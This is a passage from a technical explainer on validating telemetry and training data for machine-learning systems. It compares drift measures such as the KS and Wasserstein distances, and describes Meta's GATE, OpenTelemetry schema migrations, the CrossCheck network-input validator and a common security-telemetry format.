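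False alarms also grow with the number of rules. If each rule gives a false alarm only once every three years, 20,000 rules produce about 18 a day. Meta's engineers had a similar problem with a simple rule that notified the engineer on call if the share of records containing a feature fell by more than 30%. It gave so many false alarms that they silenced it. Some made the alerts more accurate by adjusting the threshold by hand, but this took too much effort, and they eventually abandoned the method.

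Shankar and colleagues conclude that schema validation is necessary but not sufficient. They write that most pipelines have some schema validation and still suffer many data corruptions. Part of the reason is that engineers who don't know a feature well choose loose limits, such as requiring only that it not be negative. These limits cause few false alarms but also catch few faults.

The objection is much weaker for an agent like SmartOverclock. It reads only a handful of counters, and the developers who write the rules know what those counters measure. Its limits come from the design of the hardware, so they need to change only when the hardware does. The added code can also be small. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt SmartHarvest in SOL with a full set of safeguards, the new version had 1,990 lines of code, compared with 1,900 for the original.

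Most of Meta's features record what people do, such as how many views a photo gets, and have no physical maximum. A limit that suits an ordinary weekday may be wrong on a public holiday or a year later. For data like these, a program can derive the limits from recent batches and update them daily, so engineers don't have to choose them.

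## Comparing each batch of data with earlier ones

An idle processor core retires no instructions, so a rule for SmartOverclock's counters has to accept a reading of zero. Suppose zeros normally make up 1% of a fleet's readings but rise to 6% one day because a driver update has stopped some of the counters. Every reading still passes the rule, so detecting the fault requires comparing that day's share of zeros with the normal share.

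Other faults also leave each record valid but the batch wrong. For example, a collector that fills gaps with the last known value produces plausible numbers, but too many of them are identical. To catch such faults, a program can compute statistics for each new batch and compare them with those of earlier batches, so nobody has to specify the right share of zeros in advance. The program needs a measure of how much two batches differ and a threshold above which the difference matters.

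### Significance tests on very large batches

The textbook way to compare two samples is a significance test. It calculates a p-value, the probability that two samples from the same source would differ at least as much as these two do. A small p-value, conventionally below 5%, suggests that the source has changed. The chi-square test, for example, compares the number of records that have each value with the number expected if nothing had changed.

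In *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Breck, Zinkevich and colleagues showed that a chi-square test can be too sensitive for datasets as large as Google's. They replaced 10,000 of 100 million data points, or 0.01%, with slightly noisier ones. The test raised an alert in 7 of 10 trials, although such a small change would be very unlikely to harm a model.

The test correctly detected a change in the data. But random variation shrinks as batches grow, so ever smaller changes become statistically significant. Suppose a value appears in 1% of records. In two batches of 1,000 records, its share will typically differ by about 0.4 percentage points by chance, so a rise from 1% to 1.4% could easily be random. In two batches of 100 million, the typical chance difference is only 0.0014 points. A rise from 1% to 1.01% is then about seven times that difference, and the p-value is practically zero.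 Real telemetry usually varies by more than 0.01 points from one day to the next, so a significance test on a large enough batch will raise an alert almost every day.

Testing many features also produces false alarms by chance. Even if nothing changes, a test with a 5% threshold flags about 5% of features, which is 1,000 a day in a pipeline that checks 20,000 daily. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.00025% here. That removes nearly all the alarms caused by chance, but not those caused by real but harmless changes, whose p-values can be far below the new threshold.

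### The largest change in any one value

Google's alternative measures the size of a change and ignores its statistical significance. For each value v, the program compares its share p(v) in the old batch with its share q(v) in the new one, and keeps the largest difference:

distance = maximum over v of |p(v) − q(v)|

A feature might be −1 in 1% of records because readings occasionally fail, and then in 6% of records after a bug. If no other value became more common, the other shares fell by 5 percentage points in total, so none of them changed by more than the share of −1 did, and the distance is 0.05. A team with a threshold of 0.01 would get an alert, but the change in Google's experiment could add at most 0.0001 to the distance.

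An engineer can set this threshold without knowing statistics, by deciding how much the share of a single value may reasonably change in a day. The alert can also show which value changed most, and a sudden rise in the share of −1 is a good clue to the bug.

The measure works poorly on features with many different values. If latency takes 1,000 values that each appear in 0.1% of records, a switch from milliseconds to seconds replaces nearly all of them, but no single share changes by more than 0.1 percentage points. Grouping the values into ranges helps, although the result then depends on the ranges chosen. With ranges of 100 ms, every reading in seconds would fall into the lowest range, whose share would jump from 10% to 100%.

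### Distances between cumulative curves

Two other measures avoid this choice by using the order of the numbers. Both start from a cumulative curve, F(x), which gives the share of records with a value of x or less. If 30% of requests take 200 ms or less, F(200) is 0.3.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest vertical gap between the curves of two batches:

D = maximum over x of |F(x) − G(x)|

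It is 0 when the curves are identical and 1 when every value in one batch is below every value in the other. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality metrics for medical AI, warns that the measure is unstable on small samples and sensitive to missing values.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) defines the Wasserstein-1 distance, also called the earth mover's distance, as the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. If each batch is a pile of earth, the work is the fraction of earth moved multiplied by the distance it travels. For a single numeric feature, this equals the area between the two cumulative distribution curves. The result is in the feature's own unit and has no upper limit.

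The table shows all three measures for a batch in which latency is equally likely to be any whole number of milliseconds from 1 to 1,000.

| Change to the batch | Largest change in one value | KS distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of readings become 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 995 |
| 5% of readings become −1 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 25 |
| Every reading rises by 100 ms | 0.001 | 0.100 | 100 |
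| The unit changes to seconds | 0.001 | 0.999 | 500 |

Each measure ranks the four changes in a different order. Google's measure is largest for the default value and very small for the change of unit, which gives the largest KS distance. The Wasserstein distance is largest for the 1% of extreme readings because they are so far from the rest.

### Why Meta preferred the Wasserstein distance

The KS test is a popular way to detect drift, but Shankar and colleagues found that it gave many false alarms on Meta's data. Tests based on the area between the curves were much better at flagging the batches that hurt a model, and the Wasserstein test was best. The researchers attribute the difference to the KS test's reliance on the single largest gap between the curves. They argue that if 1% of records are outliers and the rest are unchanged, the model may perform as well as before even though the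 KS statistic is large.

This argument fits Meta's version of the KS statistic better than the textbook KS distance, which 1% of records can change by no more than 0.01. Meta's researchers summarised each feature by its 99 percentiles and compared them with their averages over the past week. They used the largest difference as the KS statistic and the sum of the differences as the Wasserstein statistic. If these are differences between the percentile values themselves, a few extreme readings can make the largest one very large. In the latency example, if slightly more than 1% of readings became 100,000, the 99th percentile would rise from about 990 to 100,000. The sum would rise sharply too, though it also reflects the other 98 percentiles. Meta's result is therefore better evidence about its own implementation than about KS tests in general.

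The textbook KS distance can also cause false alarms because it ignores how far values move. Suppose a server's latency is always between 100 and 101 ms, and one day every request takes 2 ms longer. The KS distance is 1, its maximum, as it would be if the field had switched to microseconds. The Wasserstein distance is 2 for the slowdown and about 100,000 for the unit change, which is a much better guide to the likely effect on a model.

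Google's measure is the largest change in the share of any single value. The KS distance, which Meta rejected, is also a maximum, but it is the largest gap between two cumulative curves, in which many small changes can add up. When every latency in the table rises by 100 ms, Google's measure is 0.001 and the KS distance is 0.1. Google's measure also works for categories such as processor type, which have no natural order and so no meaningful cumulative curve. Meta was choosing among significance tests, which Google had decided not to rely on.

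Neither choice solves the problem of false alarms. According to Shankar and colleagues, researchers at both Google and Meta found that alerts based on large differences between distributions fire too often, especially when a dataset has many features.

### Weekends, holidays and silenced alerts

Many large differences are real and predictable. Suppose a photo gets an average of 100 views on a weekday and 150 on a weekend day. A program that compares each day with the one before will find a 50% jump every Saturday and a 33% fall every Monday.

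Comparing each day with the previous seven works better, because those always include a weekend. In this example, the previous seven days have a mean of 114 views and a standard deviation of 23. A day's z-score is its difference from the mean divided by the standard deviation. Saturday's is 1.6 and Monday's is −0.6, both well within a typical threshold of 3.

Public holidays are harder to handle. If a photo gets 200 views on a Thursday holiday, the z-score is 3.8 and the program raises an alert, because no ordinary week contains such a day. Shankar and colleagues give the examples of Black Friday and Amazon's Prime Day, which can temporarily raise the rate at which people click on ads. Pooling all past data into one average doesn't help, because earlier holidays have little effect on an average that includes hundreds of ordinary days.

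Each false alarm takes up an engineer's time, and if it blocks retraining, it also leaves an older model in use. Worse, people start to ignore the alerts. Suppose one day in 30 is bad, and a check catches 90% of bad days and raises false alarms on only 5% of good ones. Over 300 days, it will give 9 correct alerts and about 15 false ones, so an engineer who investigates them all will find nothing wrong more than half the time.

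This helps explain why Meta's engineers silenced the earlier alerts about features that had become less complete. For simplicity, they preferred one threshold for every feature, but the best threshold varied greatly between datasets. A percentage threshold also treats rare and common features alike. A feature that goes from 1% of records to 0.6% has dropped by 40%, but most predictions never used it. In an improved version of this check, Shankar and colleagues weighted each feature by its usual completeness, so rare features counted for less.

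The problem also occurs outside Meta. Shankar and colleagues cite a 2021 industrial case study by Lwakatare and colleagues, who found that most engineering teams ignored data-validation alerts, partly because the alerts didn't identify which rows or columns were broken.

### How GATE checks a day's data

Shankar and colleagues developed GATE to reduce false alarms. It stores a short summary of each day's data and compares the new summary with many earlier ones, so it never has to reread petabytes of old records. Because each day has its own summary, weekends and holidays remain distinct from other days.

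The summary contains six statistics for every feature:

- completeness, the share of records in which the feature has a value
- the mean
- the standard deviation
- the approximate number of different values
- the share of records that have the most common value
- the Wasserstein distance from the previous day's distribution

Different faults change different statistics. A stuck sensor lowers the standard deviation and raises the share of the most common value, while a renamed column lowers completeness.

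GATE then converts each statistic into an absolute z-score, using the mean and standard deviation of the previous seven days. Suppose a feature's completeness over those days was 90%, 91%, 89%, 90%, 91%, 90% and 89%. The mean is 90% and the standard deviation is about 0.76 percentage points. If completeness then drops to 60%, the score is about 40. The conversion puts a view count in the thousands and a share between 0 and 1 on the same scale. It also prevents alerts about features that grow steadily, such as a user's total number of views.

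However, a lasting fault stands out clearly only on its first day, unless somebody removes that day from the history. If completeness stays at 60% for a second day, the previous seven days include the first bad one, so the mean falls to about 86%, the standard deviation rises to about 10 points, and the score drops from 40 to 2.4. After a week at 60%, the return to normal after a repair would look like a fault.

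Scores for single features are also too noisy to use directly. A standard deviation estimated from seven days is imprecise, so the score exceeds 3 about 4% of the time even for a normally distributed statistic that hasn't changed. Across 20,000 features, that would be around 800 false alarms a day for each of the six statistics.

GATE therefore groups features that tend to change together. Engineers often create many versions of the same signal, such as whether a user watched a video for one second, two seconds or five. GATE uses about a month of summaries to measure how strongly the statistics of each pair of features vary together. It then builds a network of features, with stronger links between more closely related ones, and divides it into groups using spectral clustering. To choose the number of groups, it calculates how many independent patterns would explain 95% of the variation in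 each of the six statistics, and uses the largest result. Finally, it averages the scores within each group.

Averaging the scores makes a fault across a whole group stand out, but it can hide a single broken feature. In a group of 100 features, one score of 40 and 99 typical scores of 0.8 average only 1.2, while 100 scores of 5 average 5. Averaging suits Meta because the other features in a group usually carry much of the same information as the broken one. It is riskier if the broken feature has its own weight in the model, as with the disk temperature that suddenly arrived in thousandths of a degree.

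Each day's data are now one row of numbers, six for each group. GATE measures the distance from today's row to the row for each earlier day, except days already known to be bad. It then averages the distances to the nearest rows, using a fixed fraction of the total. With 28 good days on record and a fraction of one quarter, for example, it would use the seven most similar days. If the average is unusually large compared with past results, GATE raises an alert. An unusual day therefore passes if enough earlier days were unusual in the same way.

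An engineer who receives an alert can look up the most abnormal groups and the features in them. In one case, a model's performance had dropped, and after several days nobody had found the cause. The model had more than 10,000 features, and most had at least one abnormal statistic. Many features in GATE's most abnormal group were related to audio, which made it clear that the bug involved sound.

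### The Instagram study

Shankar and colleagues tested GATE on two Instagram pipelines that predicted whether a user would click on recommended media. The daily batches ran from June 5 to July 5, 2022, for one pipeline and from July 15 to August 15, 2022, for the other.

The researchers worked with Instagram's on-call engineers to decide which days counted as failures. A day failed if the model's prediction error rose too far above its average for the past week, if its predicted probabilities were badly calibrated, or if clicks fell too far below their weekly average. The researchers repeated the analysis with three sets of thresholds, from lenient to severe. Failures made up 17% to 33% of days in the first pipeline and 44% to 59% in the second.

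The baseline was a method Redyuk and colleagues published in 2021. It also compares a day's statistics with those of the most similar earlier days, but it doesn't group features or measure each statistic against its own recent history. According to Shankar and colleagues, it instead rescales all of a day's statistics together to lie between 0 and 1, so one broken feature can make healthy ones look abnormal. In their example, one feature has a mean of 1,993 on both days, while another's mean falls from 284,448 to 300. After rescaling, the unchanged mean goes from 0.007 to 1 because it is now the largest number in the list.

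The main measure was precision at the threshold where each method caught 90% of the bad days (90% recall). GATE's precision averaged 2.9 times the baseline's in the first pipeline and 1.3 times in the second. The reported 2.1-fold average improvement is the mean of these two figures.

The gain is smaller in the second pipeline partly because 44% to 59% of its days are bad. A program that raised an alert every day would have a precision equal to that percentage, and even a perfect method could improve on it by a factor of only 1.7 to 2.3. The first pipeline is the more useful test because its failure rate is low, like those of most of Meta's pipelines.

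But a month in which 17% of days are bad contains only about five failures, so a method has to catch all of them to reach 90%. One hard-to-detect bad day could therefore change the result considerably. Neither period included Christmas or Black Friday, so the study provides little evidence of how GATE handles major shopping days. The definition of failure also covers some real drift, since clicks can fall because users have changed their behaviour. A correct alert in this study therefore means that the model was doing badly, but the data may still have been accurate.

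GATE's advantage over the Wasserstein test was also smaller than its advantage over the baseline. Under the most severe definition of failure, the two had equal precision in the first pipeline and similar precision in the second. This suggests that comparing whole distributions is enough to find the worst faults, and that grouping features helps more with milder ones. But GATE is much faster. The Wasserstein test reshuffles the data many times to estimate each p-value, which makes it impractical beyond about 10,000 features. GATE uses the distance without a p-value and takes about 5 seconds to score a day's data from stored summaries, or 50 seconds if it also has to group the features.

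Shankar and colleagues don't recommend GATE for every pipeline. During its first week, GATE has too little history, and its alerts look almost random. If failures are very common, they no longer stand out, and the baseline may work better. In the second pipeline, the baseline's precision, averaged over all thresholds, was slightly higher than GATE's. They suggest that a simple check for a drop in completeness may be preferable when there are only a few features, as in SmartOverclock.

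### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Newer work supports the general concern about false alarms, though it doesn't repeat Google's experiment or Meta's study. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring with a public census dataset of about 30,000 records and 14 features. On days without drift, each batch was a random sample of the same data, so any alert was false.

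The population stability index, a measure common in credit scoring, did worst on small batches. It divides each feature into ranges, ten in this study, and adds up the changes in their shares. With 50 records a day, it raised false alarms on all 30 days. The average number of days with false alarms fell to 12.2 with 150 records, 1.6 with 200 and zero with 300. This is probably because 50 records leave only about five in each range, and chance can easily make that three or seven.

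These false alarms occurred because Singh's batches were so small that random variation looked like a change, whereas Google's occurred because its batches were so large that trivial changes looked significant. A threshold that works for one batch size may therefore fail for another. Singh's largest batch had 500 records, so the study didn't test what happens with 100 million.

The KS test did well in this study, raising a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30 on average and detecting the largest simulated drift, a 20-year shift in people's ages, on up to 90% of days. This is consistent with Meta's experience, because Singh counted any detected shift as a success, whereas Meta counted only days on which a model performed badly, and Meta's pipelines had over a thousand times as many features. Singh didn't test the Wasserstein distance, and the simulated days had no weekends or holidays,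 which were one of the main causes of false alarms at Meta.

Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms but caused more real drift to be missed. However, the false alarm counts in the preprint's detailed tables are identical with and without the correction, so its benefit in this experiment is unclear.

The KS test is still used on batches of network data. *Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking* (2025) applies it to consecutive batches because it suits a model that trains on one batch at a time. *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025) uses both the KS test and the Wasserstein distance. It agrees with Meta that detectors give false alarms when they ignore how much each feature matters to the model, so it weights each feature's drift by the feature's importance. Shankar and colleagues had rejected that approach for Meta because some models, such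 as deep neural networks, have no clear importance scores, and because the scores change whenever a model is retrained.

Methods that summarise each feature separately also miss faults in the relations between features. Suppose a bug matches each server's latency with another server's temperature. The batch still contains every latency and temperature, so all six of GATE's statistics stay the same for both features. But the records are useless for learning how latency and temperature are related.

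*Automated Data Quality Validation in an End-to-End GNN Framework* (Dong, Palpanas and colleagues, 2025) addresses this kind of fault with a neural network that learns from clean data how features relate to each other. The network tries to reconstruct each record, and a large error suggests that the record's values don't belong together, as with a 30-year-old chef whose income type is "pensioner". The researchers set an error threshold that 5% of the clean records exceed, and flag a new batch if more than 6% of its records do.

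Batch size matters here too, because a clean batch of 1,000 records would exceed 6% by chance about once in 15 times, while a clean batch of a million practically never would. The method also needs a training set known to be free of errors, and Shankar and colleagues say most production pipelines, including Meta's, don't have one.

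## Detecting a change of meaning when values still look valid

Comparing batches detects a fault only if the fault changes the distribution of the data, and a change of meaning doesn't always do that. Suppose a server reports the traffic it receives and the traffic it sends, in megabytes per second, and over a month the two fields have the same distribution. A software update then swaps their labels. Both fields keep their usual range, average and daily pattern, so they pass every rule in the schema and every comparison with last month's batches.

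The model's predictions can still change substantially. For example, an overload model might compute the score 0.04 × received + 0.01 × sent − 2.5, because incoming requests cause more work than outgoing replies. For a server that receives 80 MB/s and sends 20 MB/s, the score is 0.9 and the predicted probability of overload is 71%. After the swap, the same server's score is −0.9 and the predicted probability is 29%.

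### Why a test on the field alone must fail

A test on one field takes a batch of its values and either raises an alert or doesn't. The chance of an alert therefore depends only on the distribution of the batch, including the order of the values. If the old and new definitions produce batches with the same distribution, the chance of an alert is the same under both, so

detection rate = false alarm rate

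A test that raises a false alarm on 1% of normal days will detect the swap on 1% of days. Neither more data nor a better statistic will help.

If the two distributions differ, a test's detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate, but by no more than the total variation distance between them. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. If it is 0.05 for a day's batch, a test with a 1% false alarm rate can detect the change on at most 6% of days.

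The same argument applies to several fields examined together. Checking received and sent traffic together reveals the swap if, for example, peaks in sent traffic normally follow peaks in received traffic a second later. If the two fields are related symmetrically, checking both doesn't reveal the swap, and the team needs a third measurement.

Many changes of meaning alter a field's distribution, but the field alone doesn't show why it changed. Some operating systems run a short loop on an idle core. Suppose an update makes SmartOverclock's counter include the instructions in that loop. A virtual machine that works half the time at 2 billion instructions per second (IPS) and idles the other half used to average 1 billion. If the idle loop retires 1 billion instructions per second, the average rises to 1.5 billion, as it would if the customer's work had grown by half. A virtual machine that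 does no work now averages 1 billion, the same as the half-busy one did before the update.

This change would badly mislead the agent. A tight loop runs faster at a higher frequency, so raising an idle core from 1.5 to 2.3 GHz would raise its IPS by about 53%. The agent could learn that overclocking is most beneficial when the customer's workload is idle.

### Units and version stamps

The simplest outside information is a label attached to the value. If every latency came with its unit, a program could convert seconds to milliseconds before passing the value to the model. A version stamp similarly labels a whole set of definitions.

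OpenTelemetry's *Telemetry Schemas* specifies such stamps. Telemetry carries the web address of a file that lists the changes between versions. For example, a program might follow version 1.2.0, which uses a field named "deployment.environment" to record whether data come from a production system. A database that expects version 1.1.0 compares the addresses, looks up the change and renames the field to "environment" before storing the record. The program and the database can therefore move to new versions at different times.

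These files can describe only a few kinds of change. OpenTelemetry's *Schema File Format 1.1.0* has instructions for renaming fields, events and metrics, and for splitting one metric into several. It has no way to specify that a value must be divided by 1,000 or that a counter now includes kernel instructions. The files don't list permitted values or data types, so a team still needs a schema like Google's to check those.

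A stamp covers only the layer of software that writes it. If a kernel update changes what a counter includes, the collector above it will keep writing the same version number. To cover this case, each of SmartOverclock's records would need the kernel version, the driver version, the processor type and the options set on the counter. Developers also have to keep the labels correct. If someone changes a unit but forgets to change its label, the record will be wrong but look well documented.

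### An announced change from milliseconds to seconds

In 2023, OpenTelemetry changed its HTTP conventions to record the duration of a client's requests in seconds instead of milliseconds. It also renamed the metric from "http.client.duration" to "http.client.request.duration", as its *HTTP semantic convention stability migration* records.

The new name protects the people who use the data. A model that still reads the old name gets no value, and a rule that requires a value detects the problem. If the name had stayed the same, the model would have received 0.1 instead of 100 and kept running.

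Existing software keeps sending the old metrics by default. An operator can switch to the new ones or send both for a while, and developers must maintain the older release for at least six months after it starts offering both. While both are being sent, a team can confirm that the old average is 1,000 times the new one for the same traffic.

Some of the renamed fields also follow new rules. The field for a request's protocol now takes into account headers in which an intermediate server reports the protocol the user's browser originally used. If that server decrypts the traffic before passing it on, the old field may contain "http" and the new one "https" for the same request. The field for the request method now keeps only nine common methods by default and records any other as "_OTHER". This keeps the number of different values from growing without limit, according to OpenTelemetry's *HTTP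 semantic conventions declared stable*.

An engineer who treated the migration as a list of new column names would miss these changes, so even a careful announcement needs a reader who knows which models use each field. Producers also can't announce a change they don't know about, such as one caused by a bug.

### Known test inputs

Engineers can sometimes run a workload for which they know the correct reading. A test program that executes one billion instructions and then sleeps should raise the counter by about one billion, after which the counter should barely change. If the count keeps climbing during the sleep, it includes the idle loop. Sending a large file from an otherwise quiet server would expose the swapped traffic labels, because only the "sent" field should jump.

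The test has to exercise the rule that changed. For example, to find out whether a counter still includes kernel instructions, engineers need a program that calls the kernel often. The test also has to start at the source, because inserting an invented record at the collector checks only the parsing and arithmetic from there on, not the counter itself.

Processor counts vary somewhat between runs, so the test needs a tolerance and will miss changes smaller than that. Tests also take processor time from customers. Running them after every update or on a few spare servers is practical, but a fault that starts between tests will go unnoticed until the next one.

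### Matching training and serving records

Computing a field with separate programs for training and for serving is a common source of training-serving skew, because the field can mean something different in each. If a bug in the serving program attaches each latency to the wrong server, comparing the two datasets as a whole will not reveal it.

Zinkevich and colleagues explain that Google's validation system finds such bugs by joining the training data to the serving data on a key that identifies each example, then comparing the two copies feature by feature. Both copies describe the same event, so they should be equal apart from rounding, and a single mismatch is evidence of a problem. If a fault affects 1% of examples, a random sample of 300 joined pairs has a 95% chance of containing at least one affected example.

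Matching also finds features whose values change between serving and training, even if both values were correct when read. Zinkevich and colleagues give the example of an ad's click count stored in a database. The count might be 20 when the model scores the ad and 35 when the training job looks it up that night. The training data then include clicks that happened after the prediction, possibly even the click the model was trying to predict. For a new ad with a single viewer, a count of 1 in the training data would mean that the viewer clicked. The model could learn this as a perfect rule, but the count for such an ad is always 0 at prediction time.

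Zinkevich's guide to machine-learning practice recommends saving the features used at serving time and training on those saved values. A team that can't save them all can save a small fraction to check consistency. Saving everything removes skew between training and serving values, but comparing the two then can't reveal other problems. In a pipeline like Meta's, which trains on logged features, the training and serving values match even if a driver has redefined the field in both.

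### Outcomes that arrive later

Comparing predictions with outcomes can reveal a change that leaves every input looking normal. Suppose the overload model is right 90% of the time and the swapped traffic labels reduce this to 80%. Accuracy measured on 100 outcomes has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so a 10-point drop would stand out.

This check needs outcomes that arrive soon and don't come from the redefined field. It also needs a model that stays fixed for the comparison, because a retrained one may adapt to the new definition. SmartOverclock can't use this check because its reward depends on IPS, so its results would look better if IPS started to include the idle loop.

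A fall in accuracy doesn't identify the cause, either. Customers may have changed their behaviour, or another field may have broken, so the team then has to check the inputs with one of the other methods.

### Measuring the same traffic twice

When two instruments measure the same quantity, redefining one makes them disagree. Networks have many such pairs, because nearly all the traffic that leaves one end of a link arrives at the other. *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses this redundancy to check the data that control a wide-area network, the kind that connects a cloud provider's data centres.

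A central program, the controller, chooses the routes. Its inputs are the topology (which links work and how much each can carry) and the demand (how much traffic each pair of routers has to exchange). The controller isn't a learned model, but it has a similar weakness, because it computes good routes for the network its inputs describe even if that description is wrong. At one large cloud provider, incorrect inputs caused more than a third of the major outages between 2019 and 2024. In one case, the demand figures were accurate measurements, but a fault was throttling traffic on the servers, so the figures no longer described what was entering the network.

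CrossCheck, the validation program, relies on three relations between measurements of traffic:

- what one router sends onto a link should equal what the router at the other end receives
- the total entering a router should equal the total leaving it
- the load on a link, calculated from the demand and the routes, should equal the load that the routers count there

These relations hold only approximately, because packets get lost or delayed and the clocks differ slightly. In two weeks of data from a production network, the counters at the two ends of a link agreed within 4% for 95% of links. The totals for each router agreed within 0.21% for 95% of routers. The load calculated from demand was within 5.6% of the counted load on only 75% of links, mainly because routes can change during a measurement.

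Different relations catch different faults. If a router swapped "sent" and "received" on all its links, its totals would still balance, but its counts would not match its neighbours' counts on any link where traffic was heavier in one direction.

Router counters can be wrong too, so CrossCheck first estimates the true load on each link by taking a weighted vote of five values. Two come from the counters at the ends of the link, one comes from the demand, and two come from balancing the traffic into and out of the router at each end. For example, if a router's other links bring in 200 units of traffic and carry away 120, the remaining link must carry away 80. Values within 5% of each other count as agreeing, and CrossCheck chooses the group with the most weight.

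A neighbouring link's counter may also be faulty, which would make the balance wrong. CrossCheck therefore calculates the balance 20 times, each time choosing at random which measurement to use for each neighbouring link. It then sets a final load for the link with the strongest agreement and repeats the process for the others, so that reliable values can help correct doubtful ones nearby.

A wrong demand figure affects every link on the route, while a faulty router affects mostly its own links. To check the demand, CrossCheck compares the load calculated from it with the repaired load on every link, and raises an alert if too few links agree. After two weeks of calibration on data believed to be good, CrossCheck required the two loads to agree within 5.588% on more than 71.4% of links.

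The margin is narrow because the tolerance was set at a level that about 75% of links normally meet. If links varied independently, the share that agreed would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points in a network of 1,000 links and 5.9 points in one of 54, which is why the method works better on large networks. Krentsel and colleagues prove that both kinds of error shrink exponentially as the number of links grows, but their proof assumes that links vary independently, and real links share traffic.

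The researchers ran CrossCheck for four weeks on live data from the production network, without letting it affect the controller. It raised no false alarms and caught the only known bad input. A software release had started counting demand twice in one copy of the database, which doubled every figure for most of three days. The existing checks on plausible values had missed it.

One incident gives little information about the detection rate, and four weeks without a false alarm is statistically compatible with a rate of one every nine days or so. Most of the evidence therefore comes from simulations, which used 2,000 snapshots of the production network (on the order of 100 routers and 1,000 links) and 4,000 snapshots each of two smaller research networks, Abilene and GÉANT.

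| Simulated fault | Result |
|---|---|
| Missing demand, 2–3% of the total, production network | 74% detected |
| Missing demand, 5% or more of the total, production network | 100% detected |
| Demand figures raised and lowered at random, 10% of the total, Abilene (12 routers) | Nearly 90% detected |
| Up to 30% of counters set to zero, production network | No false alarms |
| Up to 4% of routers report no routes | No false alarms |

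The repair step accounts for much of this tolerance. With 30% of the counters on GÉANT faulty, comparing demand with the unrepaired counters raised false alarms more than 90% of the time, while the full method kept them below 2%. The simulations may still somewhat understate false alarms, because they started from random errors drawn separately for each link, whereas a real route change affects many links at once.

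The live trial also uncovered a difference in definitions. The demand figures were consistently 2% lower than the router counters because some manufacturers' routers include packet headers in their counts and the demand figures don't. The researchers corrected for the difference.

Redundant measurements can reveal that two definitions differ, but they can't always show which one has changed. If an update made every router report traffic in thousands of bytes, the counters would still agree with one another and would outweigh the demand, so CrossCheck would raise an alert that wrongly identified the demand as the error. SmartOverclock could use a simpler check of the same kind, since operating systems separately record how long each core is busy. If a core is recorded as idle for a full second but its counter shows a billion instructions retired in that second, the counter is probably including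 the idle loop.

### A common format for security telemetry

When a model moves to another organisation, many of its inputs change meaning at once, because each supplier names and structures its logs differently. Rahman's 2026 preprint proposes a common format, the Canonical Security Telemetry Substrate (CSTS). A small adapter converts each source into standard objects, such as users, machines and processes, and standard relations, such as a user logging in to a machine. An object keeps the same identifier in every source. Each relation also records its source and the version of the conversion rules that produced it.

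Rahman tested the format by training models in one synthetic environment and using them in another with different fields, identifiers and normal behaviour. The two tasks were to detect lateral movement, in which an intruder moves from machine to machine, and zero-day threats, which nobody has seen before. The table gives F1 scores and, for the new environment, the AUROC, which is the probability that a random malicious case gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

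| Task | Data | F1, original environment | F1, new environment | AUROC, new environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral movement | Raw fields | 0.894 | 0.135 | 0.660 |
| Lateral movement | CSTS | 0.378 | 0.508 | 0.991 |
| Zero-day threats | Raw fields | 0.217 | 0.170 | 0.593 |
| Zero-day threats | CSTS | 0.145 | 0.118 | 0.459 |

The gain on lateral movement looks large but is uncertain, and CSTS did much worse than raw fields in the original environment. In a separate test of renamed and missing fields, the preprint includes results for what appears to be the same transfer with the fields intact. There CSTS has an F1 of 0.316 and an AUROC of 0.690, barely above the 0.660 for raw fields. When Rahman renamed or removed fields, the raw-field model's F1 fell to zero, while the CSTS model's F1 stayed between 0.23 and 0.36. This is good evidence that the adapters can cope with renamed fields,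 which is a narrower claim than saying that models transfer well.

On zero-day threats, the CSTS model did worse than guessing in the new environment. Several features based on connections between machines indicated the opposite of what they did in the first environment, and a common format can't correct that.

None of these results come from moving a model between real organisations. Rahman also used public security logs, but each test set contained at most ten suspicious time windows, and he treats those runs as checks that the software works. In another trial, he calculated a novelty score for each time window in two sources from a US defence research programme. In the first source, 74 of 181 windows exceeded a threshold of 3.972, which was based on that source. None of the 16 windows in the second source did, and the highest score there was 3.879. Both sources had been converted to the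 same format, but a score that was ordinary in the first was unusually high in the second.

### Telling a real change from a change of meaning

Drift can look like a redefined field, as when a disaster disables many routers and the topology data suddenly shows much less network capacity. Operators told Krentsel and colleagues that checks based on past values can reject accurate data in such cases. Comparing the data with independent signals avoids this mistake, because links that are really down also stop carrying traffic. But when the software release doubled the demand figures, the traffic on the links stayed the same.

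Several observations help to separate the two:

| Observation | Real change | Change of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Which records change | Those of certain customers, regions or times of day | Those from one software version, device model or supplier |
| How the values change | By varying amounts | Often by a fixed factor or offset |
| An independent measurement of the same quantity | Changes too | Stays the same |
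| A known test input | Gives the usual reading | Gives a new reading |
| Old and new counting rules applied to the same work | Agree | Disagree |

The first two observations are only clues. An operating-system update can make programs run faster, which raises IPS on exactly the updated servers even though the counting rule is the same. A change in workload can also double a reading by coincidence. The last two are more reliable because they hold the work constant while the definition varies.

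A gradual rollout makes the comparison easier. If engineers install an update on a random half of the servers, a public holiday or a new customer will affect both halves about equally, so any lasting difference between them must come from the update. Engineers can then run the known test program on a few servers from each half to see whether the update changed the work or how the counter measures it.

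## Discarding bad records and falling back to safe behaviour

Comparing updated servers with the rest can take hours, but SmartOverclock has to choose a frequency every second. A pipeline that retrains daily has more time, but it still has to settle on data to train on that evening or skip a day. In the meantime, the software needs a way to handle the suspect data and keep making decisions.

### Options for a rejected record

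| Response | When it suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the record | The fault is brief and strikes at random | Less data, and bias if the fault isn't random |
| Set it aside for inspection | The rule itself may be wrong | Storage and engineers' time |
| Fill in a typical value | The model needs a number in every field | The gap disappears from view |
| Reuse the last good value | The quantity changes slowly | The value may be badly out of date |
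| Skip retraining and keep the older model | The fault affects much of the batch | The model ages |

Discarding bad records is the simplest response, but it can lose a lot of data when each record has many features. Suppose a pipeline has 20,000 features, as Instagram's pipelines do, and each one is invalid in one record in 10,000, independently of the others. Only about 14% of records would have no invalid values. Discarding every record with an invalid value would lose the other 86%, so it makes more sense there to reject only the invalid values.

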